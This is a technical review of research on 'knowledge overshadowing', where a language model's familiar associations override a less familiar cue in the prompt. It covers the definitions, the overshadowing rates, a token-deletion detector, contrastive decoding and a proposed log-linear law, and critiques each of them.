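# Measuring when a language model's background knowledge overrides the prompt

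## What it means for a default answer to override a prompt

Knowledge overshadowing is an error in which a large language model answers a prompt as if one of its words were missing, giving the reply that would be most familiar without that word. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It describes a kind of hallucination (a fluent but false output) in which the model combines parts of several true statements into a false one, even when its training text contains only true statements. Researchers measure the effect by deleting or changing words in the prompt and recording which answers remain among the model's candidates.

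*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of override with the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", which a model completes with "Kim Jong Un". He is famous and in North Korea, but he is a politician, so the answer doesn't reflect the word "singer". The paper attributes the error to "North Korea" overshadowing "singer".

### Tokens, logits and ranks

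A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Given a prompt X, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

p(y|X) = exp(z_y) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

Here z_y is the logit of token y, and the sum is over the whole vocabulary. The result is the next-token distribution. A token's rank is its position when tokens are sorted from most to least probable, so rank 1 is the most probable token and a "high rank" means one close to 1. (Some papers count from 0.) The model picks either the top token or a random one weighted by probability, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

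*Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports logits from small models fine-tuned on invented facts. One prompt concerned the energy output of a fictional "Shard Relic". The wrong, familiar answer "Output" had a logit of 40.96, and "St", the token that the prompt called for, had 38.34. The gap of 2.62 makes "Output" e^2.62 ≈ 13.7 times as probable, consistent with the reported probabilities of 91.94% and 6.67%. On another prompt, the top token had a higher logit, 49.08, but a probability of only 49.26%, because the second token's logit was 48.68. Logits are therefore comparable only within one prompt. Ranks are easier to compare between prompts, but they hide the size of the gap. Both runners-up here ranked second, with probabilities of 6.67% and 33.09%.

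The North Korean example is hard to measure with a single next-token distribution, because "Kim Jong Un" is several tokens long and the distribution covers only the first. "Kim" is also one of the most common Korean surnames, so "Kim" at rank 1 could be the start of the politician's name or a singer's. An experimenter has to let the model finish the name or choose cases in which the competing answers start with different tokens.

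A cue is a word or phrase in the prompt that should change the answer, such as "singer" in "A famous singer in North Korea is". To test whether the cue changed the answer, one compares the original prompt with a contrastive prompt, which is a copy with one part deleted, masked or replaced. Masking "singer" gives "A famous ___ in North Korea is", for which "Kim Jong Un" is a good answer. If the model produces nearly the same distribution over answers for both prompts, "singer" had almost no effect.

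### The definition

In their 2024 paper Zhang and colleagues turned this comparison into a definition. Suppose a prompt contains two conditions, A and B, and y is the continuation. Condition A overshadows condition B when

p(y|AB) ≃ p(y|A)

In words, removing B leaves the output probabilities about where they were. If A drowns out further conditions as well, one joins those into a single B. For the singer prompt, A is everything except "singer", and B is "singer". (The letters need some care. In the same paper's probing experiments, with prompts of the form "Tell me some famous A B", it is A that the model ignores.)

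Taken alone, the formula counts too many cases as overrides. In "the capital of France, a country in Europe, is", a model can give the same answer with or without "a country in Europe", and this is not a failure because the phrase is redundant. The definition is useful only where B ought to change the answer.

The formula can also be too strict. If "Kim" has a probability of 0.80 without the word "singer" and 0.45 with it, and no other token rises above 0.10, the two sides of the formula are far apart, yet greedy decoding, which always takes the top token, still outputs "Kim". The formula has no threshold for "about equal" that would decide such a case. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining overshadowing by the output, so that it occurs when the model gives the familiar answer although the prompt contains the less familiar cue. This definition is more useful for counting errors,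 but the formula remains the basis for detecting them, beginning with the 2024 detector, which deletes one token at a time to find the condition that the model ignores.

### Notation

Huang and colleagues split each prompt into a part shared by the familiar and the less familiar case and a part that differs between them.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| X_bg | shared background: the prompt text common to both cases | "A famous ___ in North Korea is" |
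| X_dom | the familiar (dominant) cue | "leader" |
| X_sub | the less familiar (subordinate) cue | "singer" |
| Y_dom | dominant output, also called the default output | "Kim Jong Un" |
| Y_sub | subordinate output: the answer that X_sub calls for | the name of a North Korean singer |

A dominant prompt, P_dom, combines the shared text, X_bg, with the cue X_dom, and a subordinate prompt, P_sub, combines the same text with the cue X_sub. Overshadowing occurs when a model answers P_sub with Y_dom, the answer to P_dom. The 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues describes the same structure, using X_share for the shared text, x_a and x_b for the cues, and Y_a and Y_b for the answers.

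With real-world text, researchers have to estimate from the likely training data which association is dominant, but when they fine-tune a model on invented facts, they know. In one group from Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning data, X_bg is "Analysis of the Starfire Crystal Engine reveals primary energy". Five different continuations, such as "output peak resonance" and "output null gravity", lead to the answer "Pure Nova". A sixth, "output cold ignition", leads to "Quantum Flux". A model that replies "Pure Nova" to the cold-ignition prompt has given Y_dom, the answer that the training examples favoured five to one.

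Huang and colleagues call X_bg "background knowledge", although it is a string of words in the prompt. Here, "background knowledge" means the associations that training stored in the model's weights, which other authors call parametric memory, and "shared background" means X_bg. An experimenter can delete X_bg from the prompt but can't delete a stored association that way, and so has to infer the association's influence from what the model does.

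### The relative overshadowing rate

The plain way to count is to run many subordinate prompts and record how often the model gives Y_dom. Huang and colleagues call this share the absolute overshadowing rate. They then divide it by the share of dominant prompts that the model answers with Y_dom, where Y_dom is correct:

relative overshadowing rate = p(Y_dom|P_sub) / p(Y_dom|P_dom)

Zhang and colleagues use the same ratio in their two papers and call it the relative hallucination rate. In a hypothetical example, a model gives Y_dom to 45 of 100 subordinate prompts and 90 of 100 dominant prompts. The absolute rate is 0.45 and the relative rate is 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.5, which means the model gives the familiar answer half as often with the subordinate cue as with the dominant cue.

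Suppose a second model also gives Y_dom to 45 of 100 subordinate prompts, but to only 45 of 100 dominant ones. Its absolute rate is the same as the first model's, so without the division the two would look equally prone to overshadowing. But its relative rate is 1, which means the cue has no effect on how often the familiar answer appears. This model has learned the familiar fact poorly, and where it has learned the fact, it applies it regardless of the cue. Early in training, a model recalls few facts of any sort, so the correction matters most when one follows a model through training, as Huang and colleagues did by sampling 500 prompts of each kind after every pass through the data.

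The ratio is unreliable when recall of the dominant fact is very low, because the denominator is tiny. Two stray answers out of 100, divided by one correct recall out of 100, give a meaningless rate of 2. The ratio also doesn't distinguish correct answers from other errors. In the first example, the model did not answer Y_dom to 55 subordinate prompts, but it may have answered Y_sub or made some unrelated error, so a low relative rate doesn't prove that the model got the answer right.

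### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and contradicting documents

A model that has never learned the name of a North Korean singer will also do badly on the example, and may well answer with the most famous North Korean it has learned about. This failure can't be distinguished from overshadowing by the output alone. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* describes how models retain rarely mentioned facts less reliably and often produce fluent falsehoods about them instead of expressing uncertainty. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists overshadowing and insufficient knowledge as separate causes.

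*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) bases its account on how rare a fact is, but Zhang and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that overshadowing comes from competition, so a fact can be overshadowed without being rare.

The counts in the 2024 paper lend this some support. Zhang and colleagues probed OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, and counted how often the relevant conditions occurred together in that text. When asked for outstanding Black scientists, the model mostly named people whom the researchers identified as white or Asian, although the less common combination still appeared 15,204 times, compared with 120,650 for its counterpart. The evidence is weaker for female AI scientists. The model's list included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, but the less common combination never appeared in the training text, compared with 431 mentions for its counterpart.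 Missing knowledge could therefore explain much of the error, though not all of it, since the model also named Fei-Fei Li.

A better check is to ask the same model again with a differently worded prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected six answers per question from three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the models were right all six times for about 66% of questions and never right for about 30%, with few in between. *HACK* then changed the prompt around the questions with six correct answers, for instance by adding an instruction to be accurate. The models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of these questions wrong across the two question sets. For example, Gemma-2-9B had correctly given "pentahedron" as the term for a solid with five flat faces, but under the new prompt it gave "pentagon", which would be a sensible answer if the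 question didn't include the word "solid".

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) set a lower bar in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, where one correct answer under any equivalent wording, instruction or sampling setting counts as evidence that the model has the knowledge. With about ten paraphrases per question, 62% of wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B were recoverable and 36% were not. More paraphrases could only lower the 36%, so it is an upper limit on the share of errors that cannot be recovered. They call the recoverable errors semantic illusions, after people's tendency to answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know it was Noah. Overshadowing closely resembles this but is narrower, because the wrong answer must be the one that belongs to the familiar case.

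An ambiguous prompt does not settle which answer is right. "The capital of Georgia is" fits both Atlanta and Tbilisi, so a model that prefers Atlanta has not ignored anything in the prompt. If the prompt also says "in the Caucasus", "Atlanta" ignores that cue and becomes an error and a candidate for overshadowing. A spread-out distribution is not enough to distinguish these cases, because low certainty can come from ambiguous queries, gaps in knowledge or competing predictions inside the model, which Simhi and colleagues list as separate sources.

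Finally, a prompt may include a document that contradicts what the model learned in training. In the singer example, both answers could come from the weights and the cue only has to select the right one, but here the document supplies an answer that the weights do not hold. Models often follow the document instead of their trained answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that, given a single source, four of five models followed it in at least 94% of cases, whether or not they had been certain of the trained answer. It also cites an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, led models to abandon the trained answer in over 60% of cases.

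Zhang and colleagues (2025) also count conflicts with documents as overshadowing, and they test their remedy on NQ-Swap, a dataset that replaces the true answer in a passage with another name. One argument for this is that a remembered answer can suppress prompt text in both settings. But failing to follow a false document and failing to notice the word "singer" require different controls, and a single rate for both would not show which failure occurred.

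### From a persistent token to background knowledge

In most of the measurements, an experimenter changes the cues in a prompt, finds that the same token stays at or near rank 1, and concludes that background knowledge is overriding the prompt. Huang and colleagues come close to stating this inference explicitly. They identify Y_dom as the token with the highest average rank across altered prompts, call it the model's "default output tendency", and say it likely reflects dominant knowledge tied to the shared background.

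The conclusion goes beyond the observed prompts and outputs to what the weights store and how strongly it acts against the cue. Deleting "singer" from the prompt leaves "North Korea", which is a legitimate reason to rank "Kim" highly. The conclusion holds only if a learned association keeps the token ranked first despite a cue that the model could otherwise have used.

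## The first detector, which deletes one condition at a time

Zhang and colleagues named overshadowing in a 2024 paper, which also made the first attempt to predict it before a model answers. Their method relies on the claim that a model overlooks a cue when the cue's familiar counterpart occurs far more often in the training text. They tested this claim first by comparing one model's answers with counts from its training text, and then by fine-tuning several models on facts in deliberately unequal proportions. The open models they used are small and old by present standards. The largest is Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters.

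### Answers from OLMo-7B beside counts from its training text

Besides the prompts about Black scientists and female AI scientists described above, Zhang and colleagues gave OLMo-7B three others. Most of the prompts have the form "Tell me some famous A B", where A might be a gender and B an occupation. The counts come from Dolma, the model's public training text.

| Prompt | Answers marked as wrong | Mentions in Dolma, familiar : less familiar |
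|---|---|---|
| outstanding male nurses | a man from soccer, a woman | 112,177 : 5,124 |
| famous homosexual marriages | Barack and Michelle Obama | 15,446 : 4,045 |
| who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity | Albert Einstein | 11,365 : 7,265 |

(The 2024 paper labels male nurses as the familiar case. In the 2025 paper Zhang and colleagues correct this to female nurses.)

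They conclude that in every example the model satisfied condition B and ignored condition A. Their own marks on the answers suggest that it partly followed both. Four of the five names in the list of nurses aren't marked wrong for gender, so the word "male" probably had some effect, even though its counterpart was 22 times as common in the training text. Two of the three marriages were between same-sex couples. Some answers also break condition B. The list of Black scientists includes an actress, and the list of female AI scientists includes a journalist.

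The size of the imbalance doesn't predict the errors well either. The model made one gender error in five when the imbalance was 22 to 1, but at about 8 to 1 most of the supposed Black scientists were white or Asian, and the negation failed at only 1.6 to 1. Five prompts with one printed answer each are too few to estimate any relationship. The probes also don't include the comparison required by the definition, which is to run "Tell me some outstanding scientists" and see whether the model gives much the same list.

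When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model, for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Yoshua Bengio and began its description of him with "While not female". The cue "female" clearly affected the output, since nothing else in the prompt would lead to a remark about his gender, but it changed the comment and not the name. Comparing whole answers with and without the cue would therefore show an effect, while comparing only the names might not.

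### Fine-tuning on lopsided facts

In a fine-tuning experiment, the researcher sets the frequencies. Zhang and colleagues took counterfactual statements from the COUNTERFACT dataset, such as "Jan Peerce performed jazz music at festivals", and turned them into questions and answers for four tasks. In the time task, the question is when an event happened, and the answer is a random future year. In the location task, the question is where it happened, and in the gender task, it is the gender of a person whose activity the prompt describes. For the negation task, they paired questions such as "who is a renowned physicist" and "who is not a renowned physicist" and gave them different answers.

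For each task they built training sets with 10, 25, 50 or 100 dominant examples for every subordinate one. They trained five models for 40 passes through the data, averaged five runs, and computed the relative overshadowing rate. The table gives this rate in percent at the mildest and most extreme imbalances.

| Model | Time, 10:1 → 100:1 | Location | Gender | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 45.7 → 70.5 | 51.2 → 74.4 | 57.8 → 68.2 | 72.7 → 83.0 |
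| Mistral-7B | 36.6 → 59.4 | 49.8 → 70.5 | 50.6 → 75.3 | 73.6 → 88.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 24.0 → 45.9 | 28.8 → 76.0 | 46.2 → 53.1 | 67.8 → 85.6 |
| Phi-2 (2.8B) | 23.1 → 50.1 | 32.6 → 67.9 | 44.0 → 53.2 | 63.1 → 69.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 16.5 → 26.3 | 30.4 → 60.0 | 42.4 → 48.2 | 33.3 → 41.7 |

Every rate is higher at 100:1 than at 10:1. The paper's stronger claim, that the rate rises consistently with the imbalance, holds for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions involve Pythia-410M, whose rate on negation fell from 44.4% at 25:1 to 36.1% at 50:1.

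The paper also claims that larger models overshadow more, but the evidence for this is weaker. The five models come from different families with different training data, so they differ in more than size. A fairer test is the Pythia family, which Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned at five sizes on synthetic prompts made of random token sequences. Averaged over the four imbalance ratios, the rate was 77.3% for the smallest Pythia (160 million parameters), 78.4% to 78.7% for the middle three, and 82.1% for the largest (2.8 billion). At 100:1, however, the smallest had a higher rate than the largest, 95.8% compared with 92.7%. Llama 2 and Mistral reached 100% at that ratio on the same synthetic prompts. The rate also rose when the shared background was longer relative to the cue.

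In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues print a sample of the location data with five dominant examples and one subordinate example. The dominant examples describe events with little in common (in one, Leonardo Balada accepts a job and moves to Paris), but the answer to each is "Dubai". In the subordinate example, the company Majorette moves its headquarters from Paris to London, and the answer is "Istanbul". Nothing in the descriptions predicts these answers. The six prompts share the same question, so a model that gives "Dubai" for Majorette may simply have learned that questions in this form usually have that answer.

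That fits the definition of overshadowing, with the question as the shared background and the event as the cue. But it is very different from the example of "North Korea" and "Kim Jong Un", where the shared words are linked by meaning to the answer. To get the subordinate prompt right, the model must also memorise an arbitrary pairing from very few examples. The tables don't show how often the models gave the correct subordinate answer, so it's unclear whether a model learned "Istanbul" but gave "Dubai" anyway, or never learned "Istanbul".

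Zhang and colleagues interpret the results as over-generalisation, in which a model applies a pattern learned from the dominant examples to cases where it doesn't hold. To test this, they measured the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is how strongly different training examples push a model's weights in the same direction. Earlier work had linked a higher ratio to better generalisation. Overshadowing rose with this ratio, and also when they increased weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that tends to improve generalisation.

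They back the interpretation with a mathematical bound on a model's error. One term of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of dominant examples, so going from 10 to 100 dominant examples makes that term about three times smaller. The bound only covers errors on dominant prompts, so it supports the idea that models learn a frequent pattern better. The evidence that models then apply that pattern to subordinate prompts comes from the experiments.

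### How the detector works

Users don't say which word in a prompt is at risk, so the detector has to search for it. Given the original prompt x, Zhang and colleagues use the following procedure.

1. Run the model on x and record its next-token distribution, p(y|x).
2. Delete one token to get a contrastive prompt x′, and record p(y|x′). Repeat this for every token in the prompt.
3. Keep only the plausible candidates, meaning tokens whose probability is not too far below that of the top token. (The 2025 paper puts the cutoff at 1% of the top probability.)
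4. Give each candidate y a score based on pointwise mutual information, or PMI, a standard measure of how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

   PMI = −log(0.5 + 0.5 · p(y|x′) / p(y|x))

5. Replace negative scores with zero. The result is called PPMI, for positive PMI.
6. Find the escape tokens, which are plausible candidates for x but not for x′. They are a sign that the deleted token mattered. For each one, add log(α / p(y|x)), where α is a constant β times the lowest probability among the plausible candidates. With β below 1 this quantity is always negative, so it acts as a penalty.
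7. If the total reaches a threshold γ, predict that the model will ignore the deleted token and give a wrong answer.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model has three plausible next tokens after "A famous singer in North Korea is": "Kim" at 0.40, "Ri" at 0.20 and "Hyon" at 0.10. The rest of the probability is spread over tokens too unlikely to count. Deleting "singer" raises "Kim" to 0.80, lowers "Ri" to 0.05 and drops "Hyon" below the cutoff, which makes "Hyon" an escape token.

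For "Kim" the ratio p(y|x′)/p(y|x) is 2, so its PMI is −log(1.5) = −0.41, which becomes zero. For "Ri" the ratio is 0.25, so its PMI is −log(0.625) = 0.47. If one adds the candidates' scores, PPMI is 0.47. The penalty for "Hyon" is log(β), because "Hyon" is itself the least probable candidate. With β = 0.5 the penalty is −0.69 and the total is −0.22, below a threshold of zero, so the detector predicts no error. With β = 0.9 the penalty is −0.11 and the total is 0.36, so it predicts an error. The prediction depends on β, which varies between model families, and the paper doesn't list the values used.

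### The sign of the score

The example also shows a problem with the printed formula, which gives "Ri" a positive score even though the cue made "Ri" more likely. According to Zhang and colleagues, a high score should mean that the deleted token is being overshadowed. They call the tokens that deletion makes *less* likely "good cases" and write that taking the positive part sets these tokens' scores to zero, but the printed formula gives them positive scores.

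| p(y\|x) | p(y\|x′) | PMI as printed | After replacing negatives with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.41 | 0 |

Deriving the formula shows why. If a fair coin decides whether the token stays in the prompt or is deleted, the overall probability of y is 0.5 · p(y|x) + 0.5 · p(y|x′). The PMI between y and the event "the token is in the prompt" is the log of the ratio of p(y|x) to that average, which rearranges to the printed expression. The score is therefore high when the token's presence makes y much more likely. Swapping the two probabilities in the formula would make it match the text, and "Kim" would then score 0.29 and "Ri" zero.

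Readers can't tell which version produced the results. Zhang and colleagues have not revised the paper since posting it on 10 July 2024, and it contains no link to code. The 2025 paper's replacement score, R-PMI, keeps only the values of tokens that deletion makes more likely. This agrees with the 2024 text and suggests that the printed formula has the ratio upside down, though the 2025 paper doesn't mention a correction.

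Swapping the ratio still wouldn't make PPMI match the definition. If the model ignores "singer" completely, every candidate has the same probability before and after deletion, so PMI is zero with either sign. Complete overshadowing therefore gets the lowest possible PPMI. The detector can still catch it, because the threshold γ is zero for Phi-2 and a total of zero reaches it. But PPMI is never negative, so at that threshold any deletion that produces no escape tokens triggers a warning, whatever the PMI scores are. In "the capital of France, a country in Europe, is", deleting "country" should leave the candidates roughly unchanged, and the detector would wrongly report an override.

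The printed function also gives one score for the whole prompt, but the procedure produces one for each deleted token, and the paper has no rule for combining them. If a single warning is enough to flag a prompt, the detector will flag any prompt that contains a redundant word.

### Comparison with always predicting an error

Zhang and colleagues report the detector's accuracy as an F1 score. F1 combines precision P, the share of warnings that turn out to be right, with recall R, the share of actual errors that the detector catches: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The values in their results table run from 42.1% to 84.3%. (The abstract gives the maximum as 82%.)

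These F1 scores mean little without a baseline, because a high F1 is easy to get when errors are common. A detector that predicts an error for every prompt has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). On the celebrity dataset, where the paper gives an error rate of 80.6% for Mistral-7B, this baseline scores 1.612 / 1.806, or 89.3%, compared with 64.1% for the paper's detector.

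The next table shows the results of this calculation for every model and dataset. For all datasets except the celebrity data, the detector's F1 is the mean of its values at 10:1, 25:1, 50:1 and 100:1. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | Error rate | F1 of always predicting error | F1 of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | Mistral-7B | 80.6 | 89.3 | 64.1 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 82.7 | 90.5 | 73.8 |
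| | Llama-2-13B | 86.1 | 92.5 | 67.5 |
| Synthetic | Llama-2-7B | 81.0 | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| | Phi-2 | 43.2 | 60.3 | 73.7 |
| | Pythia-1B | 35.1 | 52.0 | 64.1 |
| Time | Llama-2-7B | 56.4 | 72.1 | 54.3 |
| | Phi-2 | 35.8 | 52.7 | 54.2 |
| | Pythia-1B | 23.6 | 38.2 | 49.0 |
| Location | Llama-2-7B | 63.2 | 77.5 | 60.2 |
| | Phi-2 | 49.4 | 66.1 | 57.6 |
| | Pythia-1B | 36.5 | 53.5 | 54.8 |
| Gender | Llama-2-7B | 62.4 | 76.8 | 59.7 |
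| | Phi-2 | 50.2 | 66.8 | 60.4 |
| | Pythia-1B | 45.3 | 62.4 | 56.2 |

The detector loses in ten of the fifteen rows, including every row for Llama 2 and Mistral. It wins clearly in three, all with smaller models and lower error rates: Phi-2 and Pythia-1B on synthetic prompts, and Pythia-1B on time. It wins the other two by less than two points.

The comparison depends on assumptions that aren't confirmed in the paper. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies which class counts as positive, how many correct answers the test set contains, or what the celebrity dataset contains. "Error" is the natural positive class for a method meant to predict errors. If correct answers were the positive class, always predicting "correct" for Mistral-7B on the celebrity data would give an F1 of 32.5%, and the detector's 64.1% would look good. If the researchers balanced the test sets so that half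 the cases were errors, always predicting the positive class would give an F1 of 66.7% in every row. The detector would beat that in four rows, none of them from the time, location or gender tasks.

The error rates themselves may also be too high. For Llama-2-7B on time, location and gender, they equal the averages of the relative overshadowing rates from the fine-tuning experiment. Those rates exceed the true share of familiar answers whenever a model doesn't recall all the dominant facts. The correction would have to be large to change the result. For example, Llama 2 would draw level on the time task only if it recalled no more than about two-thirds of the dominant facts.

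Whether the detector beats the trivial rule of always predicting an error for Phi-2 on synthetic prompts depends on which of two figures is right. The model's average rate on these prompts is 88.7% in the fine-tuning results but 43.2% in the detection results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At 88.7%, the trivial rule would score 94.0%, and the detector would lose by 20 points. The lower figure is probably the relevant one, because it matches the average of the uncorrected rates that the paper uses to evaluate its remedy (37.6%, 40.1%, 47.2% and 47.8%). At each of those four rates, one for each imbalance ratio, the detector beats the trivial rule. So it does seem to pick up something on these prompts, which are random token sequences with no redundant words or prior meaning, but the results for ordinary language give much less reason to trust it.

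### Self-contrastive decoding

Once the detector has picked out a token, Zhang and colleagues use the same contrastive prompt to change the answer. Their method, self-contrastive decoding, lowers the score of each candidate according to how likely it is without the cue. For plausible candidates other than escape tokens, the new score is

log p(y|x) − log p(y|x′)

In the singer example, "Kim" gets log(0.40 / 0.80) = −0.69 and "Ri" gets log(0.20 / 0.05) = 1.39, so "Ri" replaces "Kim" at rank 1. For escape tokens, the score is instead log p(y|x) minus the best score among the other candidates, or zero if that difference is negative. "Hyon" scores zero, which places it between "Ri" and "Kim". Tokens outside the plausible set are excluded.

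The method lowered the rate of familiar wrong answers in every setting tested, by between 11.2% and 39.4% relative to ordinary decoding. The largest relative reduction, for Phi-2 on time at 10:1, was from 23.1% to 14.0%, and the smallest, for Llama-2-13B on the celebrity data, was from 86.1% to 76.4%. In absolute terms, these reductions are similar, at 9.1 and 9.7 points, so the relative percentages exaggerate how much the effect varies.

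Simpler remedies did worse. Repeating the less familiar cue in the prompt changed the rate by roughly 10% at most, and sometimes raised it. For Llama-2-7B on time at 25:1, the rate rose from 50.4% to 55.6%. On the celebrity data, adding instructions or asking the model to reason step by step changed the rate by at most about 4%.

If the method recovers the right answer more often than chance, the cue must have affected the distribution even though the familiar token ranked first. If the model had ignored the cue completely, p(y|x) and p(y|x′) would be equal, every candidate would score zero, and the subtraction could not single out the right answer. The error rates in the 2024 paper don't establish this by themselves, because an error rate also falls when the model replaces one wrong answer with another. The 2025 paper counts correct answers. In it, Zhang and colleagues used a revised version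 of the method, called CoDA, to raise Llama 2's score on the time task from 41.4% to 65.0%, so the override was only partial in the cases CoDA corrected.

The subtraction penalises any token that is likely without the cue, whatever the reason. "Kim" might have ranked first because training linked it to North Korea, because it is a common surname, or because most of the fine-tuning examples had it as their answer. The correction can succeed in all three cases, so its success doesn't favour the first explanation over the others.

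The same 2025 experiments also test DoLa, a rival method that deletes nothing from the prompt. It adjusts the output using the differences between the predictions of different layers inside the model. On the time task, DoLa raised Llama 2's score to 53.6%, a gain about half the size of CoDA's, and the proportions were similar for Mistral and for synthetic prompts. A method that never identifies a neglected cue can therefore achieve a good part of the improvement. Running CoDA's subtraction after deleting an irrelevant word could show how much of the rest comes from choosing the right cue, but neither paper reports that control.

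## Comparing probabilities with and without a cue, and the log-linear law

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues propose a formula for how often overshadowing happens, based on the make-up of the training data and model size. They also replace the 2024 detector with one based on a simpler score, R-PMI, and use the same comparison in a decoding method called CoDA.

### Training models on controlled data

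Nobody can count every wording of a fact in real training text, so Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on random token sequences. In their illustration with ordinary words, "Happy New" is followed by "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" by "Day". The shared background is "Happy", and a model overshadows "Groundhog" if it completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year".

They varied three quantities:

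- Relative popularity, P = m/n, is the number of training statements with the dominant output (m) divided by the number with the subordinate output (n). It ranged from 2 to 100.
- Relative length, L = (len(X_bg) + len(X_sub)) / len(X_sub), is the length of the subordinate prompt divided by the length of its cue, in tokens. It went up to 100.
- Model size, S, is the number of parameters. It ranged from 160 million to 13 billion.

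In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the cue "singer" has length 1, counted in words, and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. One of the paper's illustrations adds "a country with a unique political system and limited global interaction" after "North Korea". This raises L to 18, but the word "political" also makes a politician a more likely answer, regardless of length. The synthetic data uses random tokens, which have no meaning, so changing L there changes only the length.

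Each experiment varied one quantity and held the other two constant, with P and L fixed at 5 when they weren't the one under test. In all three cases, the relative overshadowing rate R rose roughly in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the quantity:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)

R(L) = β log(L / L_c)

R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

The constants α, β and γ are the slopes, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where each line reaches zero. Because the formula uses a logarithm, multiplying P by ten always adds the same number of percentage points to R. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 30% at P = 5 and 50% at P = 50. The formula then predicts 70% at P = 500 and 16% at P = 1, where neither answer is more common. It predicts more than 100% once P passes about 16,000, so it can only hold over a limited range. The paper doesn't list the constants or give a formula that combines P, L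 and S. It plots separate lines for a Llama, a Phi and a Pythia model.

The result for P gives some support to the claim that overshadowing comes from competition and not just from rarity. Zhang and colleagues raised P by adding dominant statements while keeping one subordinate statement in each set. (The dataset sizes confirm this, since the six ratios from 2:1 to 100:1 need 198 statements if n is 1, and ten sets of each make the 1,980 that the paper lists for each fine-tuning task.) A model therefore saw the subordinate statement equally often in each pass through the data at every value of P, yet the dominant answer replaced the subordinate one more often as P rose. The experiment doesn't show whether the dominant statements interfered with learning the subordinate fact or with recalling it later.

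The result for model size is less secure. The paper reports 19.6 million training tokens in its main text but 1.96 million in a table. Even with the larger figure, a model with 13 billion parameters has over 600 parameters for every token, so it could behave very differently from one trained on a normal amount of text. The curve also combines several model families with different designs, and it conflicts with later experiments that follow circuits through training.

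### Predicting the rate in fine-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues then used the lines fitted on synthetic data to predict R for pretrained models fine-tuned on new facts. They kept the time, location and negation tasks from 2024 and added others. In the logic task, most examples state that event A came before B and B before C, so the earliest event is A. The less common examples replace "before" with "after", which makes the answer C. The number task has many wordings of "8 < 11" and fewer of "9.8 > 9.11".

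They measured accuracy by relative prediction error:

|predicted rate − actual rate| / actual rate

The average error was 8.0%. If the actual rate is 50%, an error of this size means a prediction of 46% or 54%. Errors were slightly larger for P and L than for S, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to wording in the fine-tuning data that resembles text the models had already seen.

It isn't clear how much of this is genuine prediction. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama, the plots of R against P run from roughly 30% to 60% on time questions and from roughly 50% to 90% on logical reasoning. No single line can pass close to both, so the constants must differ between tasks. According to the appendix, L is 5 except in tests of L itself, so a difference in L doesn't seem to explain this. The paper doesn't explain how to obtain the constants for a new task before fine-tuning a model on it.

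The 2024 fine-tuning results allow a rough check of the curve's shape. For Llama-2-7B on time questions, a straight line in log P from 45.7% at 10:1 to 70.5% at 100:1 passes through 55.6% at 25:1, but the measured rate was 50.4%, a relative error of 10%. The line fits Pythia-410M's results on negation worse, because the measured rate fell between 25:1 and 50:1 while the line rises from 36.6% to 39.2%.

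### The over-generalisation argument

Zhang and colleagues again attribute overshadowing to over-generalisation, and they now suggest that the cue's representation merges into that of the shared background. The model then behaves as if the prompt contained only X_bg, which favours Y_dom. A short cue in a long prompt carries less information of its own and is easier to lose. They leave testing for this merging inside the models to future work.

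They also point out that memorisation follows a similar curve, since earlier research found that models memorise more text as its frequency, its length and the size of the model increase. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) reports a related pattern for references to research papers. Across 81 records, a similarity score for factual recall rose with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, with a correlation of 0.75, and levelled off at around 1,000 citations. This supports the first half of the argument, that models recall popular facts better, but doesn't test whether a popular fact displaces a less popular one.

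In the 2025 paper, the bound on the error for dominant prompts is:

error on new dominant prompts ≲ training error + 2μℜ + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of dominant statements and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The Rademacher complexity, ℜ, measures how well the functions available to the model could fit random noise. The factor μ limits how much the loss can change when the model's outputs change, and it depends on L through h⁻¹(L), where h increases with L. Zhang and colleagues conclude that longer shared text lowers the bound. This requires reading h⁻¹(L) as 1/h(L), because the inverse function of h would increase with L and reverse the conclusion.

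The bound leaves out the less popular facts, so it is satisfied both by a model that answers every prompt correctly and by one that answers "Year" to both "Happy New" and "Happy Groundhog". One step of the derivation assumes that the probability of a false answer approaches zero late in training. That is reasonable for dominant prompts that the model has learned, but not for subordinate prompts, where overshadowing means that a false answer has a high probability.

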